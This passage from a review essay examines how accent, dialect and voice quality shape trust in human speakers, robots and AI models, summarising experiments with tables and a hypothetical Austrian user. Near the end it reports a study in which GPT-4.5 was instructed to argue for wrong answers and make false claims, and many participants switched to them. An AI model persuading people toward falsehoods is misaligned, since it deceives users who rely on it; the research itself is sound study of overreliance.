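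Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete (2024), in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, tested accent and repetition together. They recorded 20 native speakers of Italian and 20 foreign speakers from 16 countries, which made it hard for listeners to get used to any one accent. Each of the 60 Italian participants heard only native or only foreign speakers. They first heard 40 statements and decided whether each was interesting. After five minutes of arithmetic, they heard the same 40 mixed with 40 new ones and rated how true each was on a scale from 1 to 6.

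| Speakers | New statements | Repeated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 3.58 | 4.17 |
| Foreign | 3.50 | 4.15 |

Repetition raised belief by about 0.6 points for both groups of speakers. Accent made a difference of at most 0.08 points, which was not statistically significant. A penalty as large as the one Lev-Ari and Keysar found would be about 0.25 points on this scale, and an experiment with roughly 30 listeners per accent could miss it.

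Lorenzoni and colleagues expected repetition to raise belief less for foreign speakers, because their speech is harder to process. But a second hearing might help most with a sentence that was hard to follow the first time, so one could equally expect the opposite. The study's comparison of new statements is a more straightforward test. Even there, the foreign accents may have taken little effort to follow, because listeners rated the foreign speakers almost as easy to understand as the native ones (5.07 and 5.30 out of 6).

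Some of this research concerns accents within a language, which are closer to dialects. Lorenzoni and colleagues describe an experiment by Frances, Costa and Baus, who played Spaniards statements in regional accents from Spain and Latin America. Repetition made the statements more believable, but accent did not alter that effect. However, the participants read the statements when they judged them, so any difference in listening effort had gone by then. *Do non-native and unfamiliar accents sound less credible?* (Wetzel, Zufferey and Gygax, 2021) compared familiar and unfamiliar accents in French, both native and foreign. *Lost in Pronunciation*, a master's thesis at Sabancı University (Kuyucu, 2025), reports that the study found that familiarity with an accent did not make speakers seem more truthful.

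Some later evidence does support this view. *Broken Telephone* (Avarino, Thorburn and White, 2021) reports that fluency influenced children's judgments of messages relayed by non-native speakers. Lorenzoni and colleagues cite two studies that partly confirmed Lev-Ari and Keysar's result. If the effort of understanding an accent does affect belief in trivia, the effect is probably small and depends on how much trouble the audience has with that accent.

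### Separating effort from attitudes

Background noise makes speech harder to follow without making the speaker sound foreign. Souza and Markman played statements over three levels of white noise or the babble of other voices, and listeners' belief in the statements did not change with the noise level. This seems to count heavily against the fluency view, although listeners would know that the noise was making the statements hard to follow, and people are thought to discount effort when they know its cause.

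That reply is fair, but it makes the view hard to test. If a difficulty has no effect on belief, the view's defenders can say that listeners corrected for it, if it was obvious, or that it was too slight, if it was subtle. A convincing test would have to measure what people believed, how hard they were working, and whether they knew why.

Kuyucu compared noise with accents directly by playing short personal anecdotes to 137 Turkish adults in clear standard Turkish, in standard Turkish with added noise, in an Eastern Anatolian accent and in an Italian accent. Kuyucu chose the level of noise to make the standard speech about as hard to follow as the accented speech. Listeners rated how easy the recordings were to follow, giving the clear ones 6.55 out of 7 and the other three kinds 5.06 on average.

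People rated the accented speakers as more truthful than the standard ones by 0.39 points out of 7, although on the fluency view the clear recordings should have seemed the most truthful. Grouping the speakers by accent also fitted the ratings clearly better than grouping them by how easy they were to hear. The result may not hold for a claim about drug interactions, because whether people believe a story about someone's summer depends largely on whether the speaker seems sincere.

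For *Language comprehension under uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Alberta, Puhacheuskaya (2025) asked Canadian students to judge factual statements, such as which city is the tenth most populated in Canada. The statements came from a native speaker and from foreign-accented speakers presented either as Canadians or as recent immigrants. In one experiment, 30 students heard the speakers introduce themselves but read the statements on a screen. When the students did not know a fact, they believed the foreign-accented speakers slightly less, with an average rating of 0.10 against 0.21 for the native speaker on a scale from −2 to 2, although the direct comparisons were not statistically significant. Because the students read the statements, the effort of listening to them could not explain any such gap.

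Another 33 students heard the statements aloud, and only those who spoke one language natively were more inclined to believe a foreign-accented speaker introduced as a Canadian. The fluency view predicts the opposite, because hearing the statements should increase the penalty for an accent. With samples this small, the result may not hold up.

Listeners may also make allowances for people who are still learning a language. Truong and Weber (2024), in *Investigating the effect of nativeness and speaker age on the credibility*, found that 27 German listeners believed trivia slightly more from children aged 6 to 11 than from adults (6.7 against 6.3 on a 14-point scale). Children are unlikely to be easier to understand than adults, and they certainly know less. Truong and Weber think lenience best explains the result, though people may just feel warmly towards children. If listeners are also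 lenient towards foreign speakers, this could offset any trust lost because accented speech takes more effort to understand, and a study could find no average difference even though both effects were present.

It is also hard to tell whether the effort of listening causes distrust or distrust makes listening feel like an effort. Kuyucu describes an experiment in which Americans who favoured social hierarchies found the same speaker harder to understand with a Latino accent than with an Asian one. Lev-Ari and Keysar found that speakers rated as harder to understand also seemed less believable, but either impression could have caused the other.

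The largest recent study, *Public Speakers With Nonnative Accents Garner Less Engagement* (Zewail, Boghrati and colleagues, 2025), analysed 5,367 TED Talks and found that speakers with non-native accents attracted less engagement online. Boghrati told ASU News, in *Why the voice behind the message changes how we perceive it* (2026), that the gap in views and likes remained after the researchers controlled for factors such as the speaker's fame, topic, race and gender. The researchers also ran an experiment with 462 American adults and repeated it with 916. Listeners found the same speaker less warm with a Persian accent than with an American one, and both stereotypes and listening effort seemed to reduce engagement.

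A person can watch a talk to the end without believing it, so these results are only indirect evidence about trust in advice. But engagement may matter when the advice is long. If a tiring voice makes the woman in Upper Austria stop listening after "yes", she will miss any warning that follows.

Evidence from hiring favours stereotypes over listening effort as an explanation for accent bias. Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?*, combined 139 results and found that people considered candidates with standard accents more hireable, by about half a standard deviation. The bias was stronger for jobs that involve a lot of communication, as one would expect if ease of understanding mattered. But differences in how easy the candidates were to understand did not significantly change the size of the bias, while perceptions of their social status were associated with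 it.

### What the view predicts for synthetic voices

If people believe what is easy to hear, clear synthetic speech should be more believable in any accent. Even a Bavarian listener should believe a clear voice in standard German more than a muffled one in Bavarian. Kuyucu cites studies in which distorted audio or a poor microphone lowered people's opinion of a speaker, although noise had no effect on belief in Souza and Markman's study. A developer might therefore be able to make an assistant more believable just by improving its sound quality.

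On this view, a dialect should help only where the listener finds it easier to follow. The woman in Upper Austria has heard standard German on the news all her life and may understand it without effort, so a Bavarian voice would be no more believable to her. Someone who seldom hears the standard variety would benefit more from dialect. If the synthesizer mispronounces dialect words, or uses a version of Bavarian from a region she doesn't know, she should find the dialect voice less believable than the standard one. Similarity-attraction predicts that she will prefer the dialect even when she understands both voices without effort.

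Any advantage should also shrink with exposure, perhaps quickly. Lorenzoni and colleagues cite research in which listeners overcame the initial slowdown in processing a foreign accent in less than a minute. Real dialects may take longer because they also contain unfamiliar words. But a user who talks to an assistant every day should soon adapt to its voice, so a 20-minute experiment might exaggerate the long-term effect of a familiar one. If people still trusted a dialect voice more after months of use, when the standard voice had become just as easy to follow, listening effort would be a poor explanation. Showing the words on the screen should also reduce the advantage, since the user could read anything she found hard to hear.

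Speech that is easier to understand does not necessarily lead to overreliance. It can prevent misunderstandings, such as hearing "fifteen" millilitres as "fifty", and may leave listeners more attention for noticing when an answer makes no sense. Lev-Ari and Keysar's published averages combine true and false statements, so they cannot show whether an accent affects how well people tell the two apart.

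The likely size of the effect also matters, because a five-point rise in confidence changes what someone does only if she was already close to the confidence she needs to act. If the woman needs to be at least 90% sure the cough syrup is safe before she takes it, she would take it after a rise from 87% to 92% but not after one from 60% to 65%. Repetition had a much larger effect than accent in Lorenzoni and colleagues' experiment, so an assistant that repeats a mistaken claim at the end of its answer may gain more undeserved belief than one that switches to the user's dialect.

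## The view that people trust the speech they expect of an expert

People have ideas about how a doctor or a newsreader ought to talk, and most now also have an idea of how a computer talks. The third view is that people trust a voice more when it fits these expectations. The woman in Upper Austria has read package leaflets and heard health news in standard German all her life, so standard German may sound right to her for a question about cough syrup, even if she speaks Bavarian at home and enjoys hearing it. This view therefore predicts that she may trust the dialect voice less, whereas similarity-attraction predicts that she will trust it more.

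If this view is correct, the standard voice may be the one people trust too much. An assistant that sounds like a newsreader would gain some of a newsreader's authority, whether or not its answers were good.

### Why standard speech sounds competent

Kuyucu describes standard-language ideology, the belief that one variety of a language is correct and the others are inferior. Nothing in the sounds or grammar of the standard variety makes it better. Powerful groups spread their own way of speaking until it seems to have no accent. Turks call "unaccented" Turkish "Istanbul Turkish", which shows that it is a regional accent too. Because people associate the standard with education and status, they also hear it as a sign of competence.

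People whose own speech is non-standard often make the same association. In an experiment that Kuyucu cites, Yook and Lindemann found that Koreans who spoke English as a second language rated native speakers of English more favourably than speakers with a Korean accent, the opposite of what similarity-attraction would predict.

Listeners usually rate non-standard speakers as less competent than standard speakers but equally warm or warmer, a trade-off that psychologists call compensation. One explanation is that a low-status group takes pride in being friendly or honest, and a high-status group can concede those virtues without giving up its claim to competence. Soukup's students in Vienna similarly rated the same speakers as less educated but more honest when they spoke dialect.

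Whether dialect raises or lowers trust should then depend on how much each quality matters to the listener. If the two effects simply add up,

change in trust = (weight of competence × change in competence) + (weight of warmth × change in warmth)

In Kuyucu's experiment with personal anecdotes, speakers with non-standard accents scored 0.31 lower for competence and 0.25 higher for warmth. Perceived truthfulness rose by 0.32 with each extra point of competence and by 0.40 with each extra point of warmth. The loss from competence was therefore about 0.10 (0.32 × 0.31) and the gain from warmth was also about 0.10 (0.40 × 0.25), so the two cancelled out.

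Yet listeners found the non-standard speakers more truthful overall. Kuyucu attributes this to warmth, but seeming warmer only made up for seeming less competent, so something else must explain most of the speakers' advantage. Perhaps listeners felt that people who kept their accents were trying less hard to impress.

The weights of competence and warmth probably change with the subject. If competence counted twice as much, as it might for medical advice, the same changes in the two would lower trust by 0.10 overall. Kuyucu cites an earlier study with Mouratidis in which Turkish listeners found science news less plausible in an Eastern Anatolian accent than in the standard accent. Half of the non-standard speakers in the anecdote experiment had that accent, and it did no harm there. Unlike an anecdote, a science report requires a speaker who understands the subject.

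Listeners apply some of these stereotypes to machines. In *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (2024), 85 American students learned facts about computers and about relationships from an app, TutorBot, whose synthetic voices had either an American or a Castilian Spanish accent. Students rated the Spanish-accented tutor as less competent, knowledgeable and helpful, but no less likeable. They remembered its facts just as well and could read the words on the screen, so trouble understanding the voice probably doesn't explain the lower ratings.

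The gap in how knowledgeable the tutors seemed was wider for relationships than for computers, which doesn't fit the idea that competence matters most on technical subjects. The experiment also used a foreign accent, so it provides little evidence about how people react to their own dialect.

### Local accents in assistants and robots

Niculescu, White and colleagues (2008), in *Impact of English Regional Accents on User Acceptance of Voice User Interfaces*, had 64 Singaporeans compare two help-desk assistants that gave identical information, one with a Singaporean accent and one with a British accent. Participants ranked the British-accented assistant higher for speech quality, politeness, ease of dialogue and trustworthiness, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the Singaporean one.

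This seems to contradict the Swedish and American results of Dahlbäck and colleagues, but prestige could explain the difference. Neither Swedes nor Americans have much reason to regard the other's accent as more correct than their own, whereas Singapore is a former British colony where British English has long served as a model. Niculescu and colleagues similarly concluded that cultural biases had outweighed the appeal of a shared background. However, participants heard only one voice for each accent and may have preferred the British voice for reasons other than its accent. Rankings also don't show how strong the preference was.

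*Ick bin een Berlina* (2024) describes a better-controlled comparison. The researchers showed 120 native German speakers a 31-second video of NAO, a small humanoid robot, talking about a Picasso painting. One man recorded the text in both standard German and Berlin dialect, and each participant heard one version. Trust averaged 4.72 out of 7 for the standard version and 4.59 for the dialect, while perceived competence averaged 3.83 and 3.78. Neither difference was statistically significant.

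The tiny gap in competence ratings is a problem for this view. Germans associate the Berlin dialect with the working class, and the robot was discussing modern art, so the view implies a larger gap. The link between competence and trust fits the view better, since ratings of the robot's competence accounted for about 40% of the variation in trust, whichever variety it spoke.

Participants who said they spoke the dialect well also trusted the dialect-speaking robot more (a correlation of 0.27), as similarity-attraction predicts. How often they spoke it did not significantly predict trust. The correlation between dialect skill and trust in the standard-speaking robot was only 0.09, but the two correlations do not differ reliably (a significance test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.3). People who speak the dialect well might just be a little more trusting of robots in general.

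The other robot studies that *Ick bin een Berlina* reviews had mixed results. In one British study, about 4% of participants wanted a robot to have their own accent, while 37% chose Standard Southern British English. A synthetic guide with a standard Austrian accent seemed more educated, competent and trustworthy. But people who often spoke Franconian, a dialect of northern Bavaria, found a Franconian-speaking robot more competent, and a robot was accepted more readily in Norwegian hospitals when it spoke the local Trøndersk dialect.

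Some of this disagreement may reflect how people regard each dialect. In a German survey, about 30% of people found Bavarian appealing, compared with about 7% for the Berlin dialect. If Austrians feel the same way, a Bavarian voice might reduce an assistant's authority less than a Berlin one.

In an experiment by Andrist and colleagues, which the same paper cites, native speakers of Arabic complied more often with robots that spoke standard Arabic. Robots that spoke a dialect did better when they showed both high knowledge and rhetorical skill. A dialect speaker may therefore have to demonstrate competence that listeners assume in a standard speaker.

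### African American English, Queer slang and reliance

The largest test of reliance used written language rather than voices. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang, which is used mainly by LGBTQ+ people in the United States, for *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025). They expected both groups to trust and rely on a language model more when it used their own dialect or slang.

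Each participant watched two short videos that psychologists use to show how much people miss. In one, players pass basketballs while someone in a gorilla suit appears, and in the other, clothes and the background change colour during a card trick. Participants were then asked ten questions about each video, such as what colour the woman's watch was. A separate group had rated these questions as difficult.

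For every question, participants saw the opening words of a suggested answer and decided whether to use it or work out the answer themselves. The suggestions were in standard American English for one video and in the participant's sociolect for the other. "Of course, I think it's" became "Fa sho, I feel like it's" in African American English, and "Hello there" became "Hello superstar" in the slang version. The researchers prepared the phrases in advance with help from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, which translated the standard openings into African American English and wrote the slang greetings while imitating well-known drag and Queer performers.

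The suggestions stopped before giving the answer, so the share that a participant accepted measures willingness to take an answer without seeing it. It does not measure calibration, because participants had no correct or incorrect advice to accept or reject, although the researchers told them that they would gain points for using a correct suggestion and lose points for using a wrong one.

The analysis covered the 399 speakers of African American English and 406 users of Queer slang who said that one agent definitely used their sociolect and the other did not use it at all. In the table, *d* is the size of a difference, measured in standard deviations.

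| Measure | Speakers of African American English | Users of Queer slang |
|---|---|---|
| Standard suggestions accepted | 72.0% | 71.2% |
| Sociolect suggestions accepted | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| Difference in reliance | *d* = 0.12, *p* = 0.03 | *d* = 0.08, *p* = 0.09 |
| Trust | Higher for standard (*d* = 0.19) | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher for standard (*d* = 0.20) | No significant difference |
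| Frustration | Lower with standard (*d* = 0.22) | Lower with standard (*d* = 0.25) |
| Social presence | No significant difference | Higher for slang (*d* = 0.23) |
| Preferred the standard agent | 70% | About half |

Speakers of African American English clearly preferred the standard agent, but their behaviour changed only slightly. Their acceptance rate was about 3.5 percentage points lower when suggestions were in their own sociolect, or roughly one fewer accepted in every 28. Because the experiment did not vary the accuracy of the suggestions, it cannot show whether the additional ones they didn't accept would have been mostly wrong or mostly right.

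According to the paper's abstract, both groups relied more on the standard agent, but the 2.5-point difference for Queer slang was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The two gaps are also too close to establish that the groups differed in reliance.

Users of Queer slang felt more social presence (a sense of connection with the agent) when it used their slang, but they did not trust it or rely on it more. This result fits the idea that friendliness matters little when someone needs a fact, such as the colour of a watch.

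Some of the translations also made the suggestions sound less confident, which may have caused part of the difference in reliance among speakers of African American English. "I believe it's" became "think it's", and "fairly certain" became "kinda certain". Basoah and colleagues took these phrases from earlier research, in which people relied on 64% of answers that began "I believe it's" but only 44% of those that began "I think it's". A fall of 20 points on one suggestion in ten would lower the average by two points, more than half of the observed gap. Those earlier rates may not apply to these questions, but the gap was smaller for the slang versions, which left the confidence wording unchanged.

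### The reasons users gave

When speakers of African American English explained their preferences, they most often praised the standard agent for being easy to understand (15.6% of comments) or suitably formal (11.6%). They also described it as reliable more often than the agent that used African American English (5.4% versus 2.0%). One participant expressed standard-language ideology about their own sociolect, saying that the standard agent sounded intelligent while the other did not seem to know "proper English".

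Other participants objected to the imitation. They called it unnatural (3.4% of comments), unserious (2.6%) or disrespectful (1.4%), and one said it sounded like a joke. Some felt the agent was stereotyping or mocking Black culture. One participant particularly disliked the idea of an AI using such language if its programmer wasn't Black.

Users of Queer slang were more divided. They expressed enjoyment in about 32% of their comments on the slang agent, and one participant liked "being called diva". But they complained of exaggerated slang in 7.0% of the comments and called it disrespectful in 5.3%. One participant pointed out that even people who use the slang don't use it constantly.

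Basoah and colleagues suggest that the groups reacted differently because of how people learn the two sociolects. Many speakers of African American English grow up with it at home, whereas most people learn Queer slang later in life. Imitating the language someone's family speaks may feel more intrusive than imitating expressions they picked up as an adult.

They also describe the imitation as a form of appropriation. Using a sociolect can amount to claiming membership of the group that speaks it, and a language model cannot belong to that group. On this account, correcting the model's grammar would not remove the offence, and a more convincing imitation might make it worse because the false claim of membership would be harder to spot.

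### How people expect a machine to talk

Some participants thought an AI should speak standard English. That expectation is separate from any belief about expertise. Someone might take medical advice from a doctor who speaks Bavarian but find the same dialect absurd from an AI on their phone.

In *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning*, Ravi, Stevens and colleagues (2026) asked 33 teachers to work in groups of three with a voice assistant, Phoenix. The groups discussed their favourite fruit, then ranked the items most useful for surviving an emergency at sea. Phoenix spoke with a British, Indian or African American accent but always ran on the same language model with the same instructions. The sound failed in two groups assigned the African American voice, so those teachers had only text.

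The teachers' ratings of Phoenix's proficiency, manners and personality did not differ significantly between conditions. But only 31 teachers completed the survey, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The teachers' drawings of Phoenix varied much more. Nine of the ten teachers who heard the British accent drew a machine, as did five of the six who had only text. Twelve of the 17 who heard an Indian or African American accent drew a person. Ravi and colleagues suggest that people associate British voices with machines because so many voice assistants and fictional computers have them.

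The researchers then examined videos of one group for each accent. The group with the British voice used Phoenix as a reference tool, asking it about facts and having it break ties. The group with the Indian voice asked for its opinion while they were still deciding and often took its advice. The group with the African American voice never settled on a role for Phoenix, but at the end they asked it to approve their list. When it repeatedly got their ranking wrong, they laughed at it and called it an idiot.

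If accent does influence the role people give an assistant, it could affect how much they rely on it without changing how they rate it. People may ask an assistant for one fact if they treat it as a reference book, but let it shape the whole decision if they treat it as a colleague. Ravi and colleagues also suggest that the British-voiced Phoenix had less trust to lose because the teachers had never treated it as a partner.

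These explanations are tentative. Each accent had only one voice, and a different researcher supervised each condition, so a difference between groups could come from the voice, the supervisor or the three people at the table. Most of the teachers were white Americans, so the study compares stereotypes about accents rather than the effects of a familiar accent.

Several studies have asked speakers how a model should address them. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE -- But When Should it?* (2025), Black Americans favoured mainstream English for formal or task-based exchanges and were open to African American English in casual ones, but they wanted to choose when the model switched. Given those preferences, Basoah and colleagues tested the sociolects in an unfavourable setting, because their participants answered factual questions and could not choose how the agent wrote.

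Dialect speakers in South Tyrol, a largely German-speaking province of Italy, generally consider themselves proficient in standard German. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) suggests that they will simply use it with language technology, though no one has systematically studied how they react to technology that answers in dialect. The woman in Upper Austria may likewise never have thought of asking for a dialect voice.

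Such expectations may partly result from what developers have built. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) reports that features of non-standard varieties are rare in chatbot traffic and training data, and that chatbots reply in standard English by default. People who have only used chatbots that reply in standard English will find one that uses a dialect strange. If the strangeness wears off with use, measurements from a single short session will exaggerate how much the dialect reduces trust.

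### Dialect or a bad imitation of it

An obvious objection to these results is that people were rejecting bad imitations rather than dialect itself. An outsider's impression of Bavarian, for example, is weak evidence of how appealing people find the real dialect.

The phrases in *Not Like Us, Hunty* give this reply some support. To check the African American English phrases, the researchers asked people of all backgrounds which variety they most associated with each one, and kept those that at least four out of five assigned to African American English. A caricature would pass this test easily, perhaps more so than natural speech. It would also pass the later check, in which the researchers asked participants only whether the agent sounded like it was using the sociolect.

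At least one phrase looks wrong. The suggestion about the colour of the woman's watch began "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be". In African American English, "be" typically describes something habitual, and the study's own translation of "what homey be doin" is what a friend is "usually doing". The colour of a watch in one short video is not a habit, so fluent speakers probably noticed the mistake.

A chatbot can also fail by using a dialect grammatically but sounding like the wrong person. The chatbots in *Finding A Voice* (2025) were supposed to sound like a middle-aged African American woman, but evaluators noted that most of the models sounded more like a young man.

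Native speakers are also the most likely to notice such errors, which could make them seem to dislike their own dialect. *Ick bin een Berlina* cites a hotel study in which a robot used synthetic Franconian. Dialect speakers tended to view the robot slightly more negatively, though not significantly so, and the paper suggests that they may have heard mistakes that others missed. The Berlin experiment avoided this problem by using one human speaker for both versions, and it found no significant loss of trust.

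But bad imitation cannot explain all of these results. Soukup's speakers were real people using real dialect, and listeners still judged them less educated when they used it. In *Finding A Voice*, the weaker African American English settings scored well for fidelity and grammar, yet adding more features of the sociolect lowered African American evaluators' ratings of the text chatbots. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, far more comments praised the standard agent as clear or formal than called the other agent unnatural.

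*DialectLLM* (2026) offers the most direct evidence against the reply. Native speakers of six varieties of English, including Indian and Irish English, chose which of two responses better represented how a model should respond in their dialect. One response used the dialect as a user might, and the other used a version meant for an assistant. The speakers often found features natural for a user but inappropriate for an assistant, objecting for example that the user version was too informal. They may therefore want a model to use a formal register of their own variety, as a local doctor might with a patient.

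To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need to vary the quality of the dialect independently of who seems to be speaking. She could recruit several people who speak both Bavarian and standard German, have them put the same advice into both, and record them. She could then make a flawed synthetic version of each recording. Listeners would hear either a genuine or a flawed version, and she would tell half of them that the adviser was a person and half that it was an AI. The explanations predict different losses of trust compared with a standard voice:

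| Explanation | Genuine dialect, "a person" | Genuine dialect, "an AI" | Flawed dialect, "an AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People dislike bad imitations | No loss | No loss | Loss |
| Dialect does not sound expert | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Dialect does not suit a machine | No loss | Loss | Loss |

Before the experiment, other fluent speakers from the same area should rate how authentic each version sounds, without knowing its source. The experiment should also compare the flawed dialect with an equally flawed standard version, since people may distrust any voice that makes mistakes. The advice should sound equally confident in both varieties, and some of it should be wrong, so that the experiment can measure overreliance and underreliance as well as trust.

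Two additions would test the remaining explanations. If dialect lowers trust because it does not sound expert, it should do so more for advice about medicines than for advice about the hay harvest. If listeners object to appropriation, they should object less when they learn that people from Upper Austria built the assistant and chose its voice.

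## Whether accuracy outweighs voice once users can see mistakes

Most of the experiments described so far were short and gave listeners no way to find out whether the advice was right. On the fourth view, a voice should matter most in these conditions, because the listener has little else to judge by. The voice sets her first impression, but once she can see the adviser's record, that should matter more.

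A simple statistical model treats the first impression as an imaginary track record. Suppose a familiar voice makes the woman in Upper Austria as confident as if she had already seen the assistant get eight answers out of ten right, while an unfamiliar voice is worth only six out of ten. She then checks *n* more answers and finds that *k* of them are correct. Her estimate of the assistant's accuracy becomes

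estimate = (imaginary correct answers + *k*) / (10 + *n*)

If the assistant is right half the time, after checking ten answers she estimates its accuracy at 65% with the familiar voice (13/20) and 55% with the unfamiliar one (11/20). After 40 answers, her estimates are 56% and 52%, so the familiar voice's advantage has shrunk to four percentage points, from 20 before she checked any.

But *n* includes only the answers she has learned were right or wrong. She learns whether a train time was right when the train arrives. She may never learn whether the cough syrup was safe with her blood-pressure tablets, since feeling fine the next day could be luck. If *n* stays at zero, the voice affects her trust as much as it did at first, however long she uses the assistant.

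### An investment game with accented partners

*Trust in artificial voices* (Torre, Goslin and colleagues, 2018) used the iterated investment game, which gives people feedback after every decision, to study accents. In each of 20 rounds, a player receives £8 and decides how much of it to send to a partner. The experimenter triples whatever she sends, and the partner returns some of it. If she sends £4, the partner gets £12. If the partner then returns 150% of her investment, she gets back £6, which brings her to £10 with the £4 she kept. If the partner returns 60%, she gets back £2.40 and ends the round with £6.40.

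The partner was really a computer program. "Generous" partners returned between 120% and 240% of the investment, and "mean" ones returned between 0% and 120%. Before each decision, the player heard a sentence in the partner's voice, usually about strategy. The amount she sent measured her trust, and unlike with a rating, she lost something if she was wrong.

In the first experiment, 44 British players heard one man with a standard southern English accent and one with a Liverpool accent. The second compared standard and Birmingham accents, with two women for each accent and 108 players. Torre, White and colleagues (2023) later used four accents, with three women for each, and analysed the investments of 83 players in *The irrepressible influence of vocal stereotypes on trust*. All three experiments used recordings of human voices.

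| Experiment | Partner's accent | Average sent to generous partners | Average sent to mean partners | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, first | Standard | £6.34 | £2.14 | £4.20 |
| 2018, first | Liverpool | £5.30 | £3.06 | £2.24 |
| 2018, second | Standard | £5.81 | £3.05 | £2.76 |
| 2018, second | Birmingham | £5.46 | £3.56 | £1.90 |
| 2023 | Standard | £6.29 | £2.72 | £3.57 |
| 2023 | Birmingham | £6.29 | £2.09 | £4.20 |
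| 2023 | London | £5.98 | £2.45 | £3.53 |
| 2023 | Plymouth | £6.01 | £2.41 | £3.60 |

In both 2018 experiments with accents, players sent more money to a partner with a standard accent than to one with a regional accent when the partner was generous, but less when the partner was mean. Torre and colleagues call this a congruency effect and suggest that people expected more of the standard voice, so they rewarded it for meeting that expectation and punished it for falling short. Ravi and colleagues cite similar findings that very human-like accents can raise expectations of an assistant and so reduce trust when it performs badly.

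Torre (2017), in *The impact of voice on trust attributions*, describes the first experiment round by round. Players with a mean partner initially sent more to the standard speaker, but after the first three rounds they sent more to the Liverpool speaker. The fourth view predicts that the standard voice will lose its early advantage, but not that it will end up at a disadvantage.

The last column of the table roughly shows how well players told good partners from bad ones. Ideally they would have sent all £8 to a generous partner, who never returned less than 120%, and little or nothing to a mean one. In 2018 they came closer to this ideal with the standard voice. If the same held for advice, a voice that people trusted at first would not necessarily leave them more exposed to a bad adviser, because they would stop relying on the adviser sooner after getting bad advice.

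However, the 2023 experiment did not reproduce the pattern. Players sent less to a mean partner with a Birmingham accent than to a mean partner with a standard one, whereas players in 2018 had sent more. Torre and colleagues suggest that the new Birmingham speakers may have sounded trustworthy at first, so players punished them for being mean. But when the same players rated other speakers with these four accents for trustworthiness, they ranked Birmingham last. The congruency effect can explain either outcome if researchers infer first impressions from the result, so testing it requires measuring those impressions beforehand.

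The 2023 paper's main conclusion is that accent kept influencing investments despite 20 rounds of evidence about the partner. Players sent an average of £4.55 to partners with a standard accent and between £4.14 and £4.26 to those with other accents, and the researchers found no sign that the gap changed during the game. In the model above, a first impression worth ten observations should have lost two-thirds of its effect by the end. The result is only weak evidence against the fourth view, because the gap was at most 41p, and an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect that such a small gap was shrinking. Generous partners received £3.74 more than mean ones, about nine times the largest difference between accents, so "irrepressible" is a strong word for the influence of accent.

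Sharing the partner's accent made no detectable difference. About half the players came from southwest England, but the Plymouth speakers did no better than those from London or Birmingham. Similarity-attraction predicts they would have, although the researchers did not design the experiment to test this. Players also seem to have learned about individual speakers rather than accents. After the game, they rated new speakers with a partner's accent the same whether that partner had been generous or mean. Someone who learns to distrust one assistant with a Bavarian accent might therefore not extend that distrust to another with the same accent.

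Tone of voice had even less effect than accent. In *The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours* (Knight, Lavan and colleagues, 2021), one man recorded short phrases such as "Get ready, it's me" in a cheerful and a neutral tone. Listeners in a pilot rated the cheerful version much more trustworthy, at 5.29 out of 7 against 4.17. But 80 other people then played the game with ten units of experimental money per round, and they sent a generous partner almost the same average amount with either voice: 7.68 units with the cheerful one and 7.61 with the neutral one. Even in the first round, before anyone knew how the partner would behave, the difference between the cheerful voice (6.15) and the neutral voice (5.70) was not statistically significant.

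The game is a favourable test for the fourth view because players see the result of every decision within seconds. But it differs from advice, since a partner who returns money shows goodwill rather than the knowledge an adviser needs.

### Children choosing between accent and accuracy

Developmental psychologists have studied a situation closer to taking advice. Children have to learn most of what they know from other people, who sometimes disagree with each other.

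Kinzler, Corriveau and Harris (2011), in *Children's selective trust in native-accented speakers*, showed preschool children videos of two people, one with a native accent and one with a foreign accent. Each spoke for ten seconds and then silently demonstrated a different use for an unfamiliar object. The children tended to copy the native speaker. The effort of understanding a foreign accent is unlikely to explain this, because the children learned how to use the object by watching.

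In *Accuracy Trumps Accent in Children's Endorsement of Object Labels* (Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris, 2013), a native speaker and a speaker with a foreign accent gave unfamiliar objects different names. The 61 children were three, four and five years old, and each age group preferred the native speaker's names. When the researchers then set accent against the speakers' past accuracy, accuracy outweighed accent.

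Preferring the native speaker was reasonable at first, since native English speakers are a good guide to what things are called in English. But children also favour familiar accents on topics where speakers with those accents know no more than others. *The Quest for Truth* cites accent effects on children's beliefs about the physical world as well as local culture.

Accuracy can outweigh even a difference of language. In *Now you're speaking my language!*, English-speaking three- and four-year-olds watched an English speaker and a Spanish speaker name four familiar objects. One speaker named the objects correctly and the other named them incorrectly. Both then named four unfamiliar objects, and the children were more likely to choose the names given by the speaker who had been accurate, even when that was the Spanish speaker.

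These results support the fourth view, but the children had two advantages over someone asking an AI for advice. They already knew the names of the familiar objects, so they could spot the mistakes themselves, and the speakers differed greatly in accuracy. Suppose an adult can check 20 answers from each of two assistants, one right 90% of the time and the other 80%. There is about a one in four chance that the worse assistant will get at least as many right as the better one. So voice could keep affecting her choice for a long time even if she ignored none of the evidence.

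### Advisers that are always wrong

Without feedback, adults may fail to notice even an extreme difference in accuracy. The best evidence comes from four written-chat experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

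In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. On the four opening questions, it gave some people four right answers, some two, and others none. On the fifth, it always argued for a different answer from the person's own, and the researchers recorded how many people switched to its answer.

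| Experiment | Feedback after each question | Switched after four right answers | Switched after two right and two wrong | Switched after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third (203 students in conversations) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third (203 students in conversations) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

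In the first two experiments, people felt unsure about the final question, so many might have switched answers anyway. The third used the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. It also randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the result cannot be explained by differences between two groups of students tested at different times.

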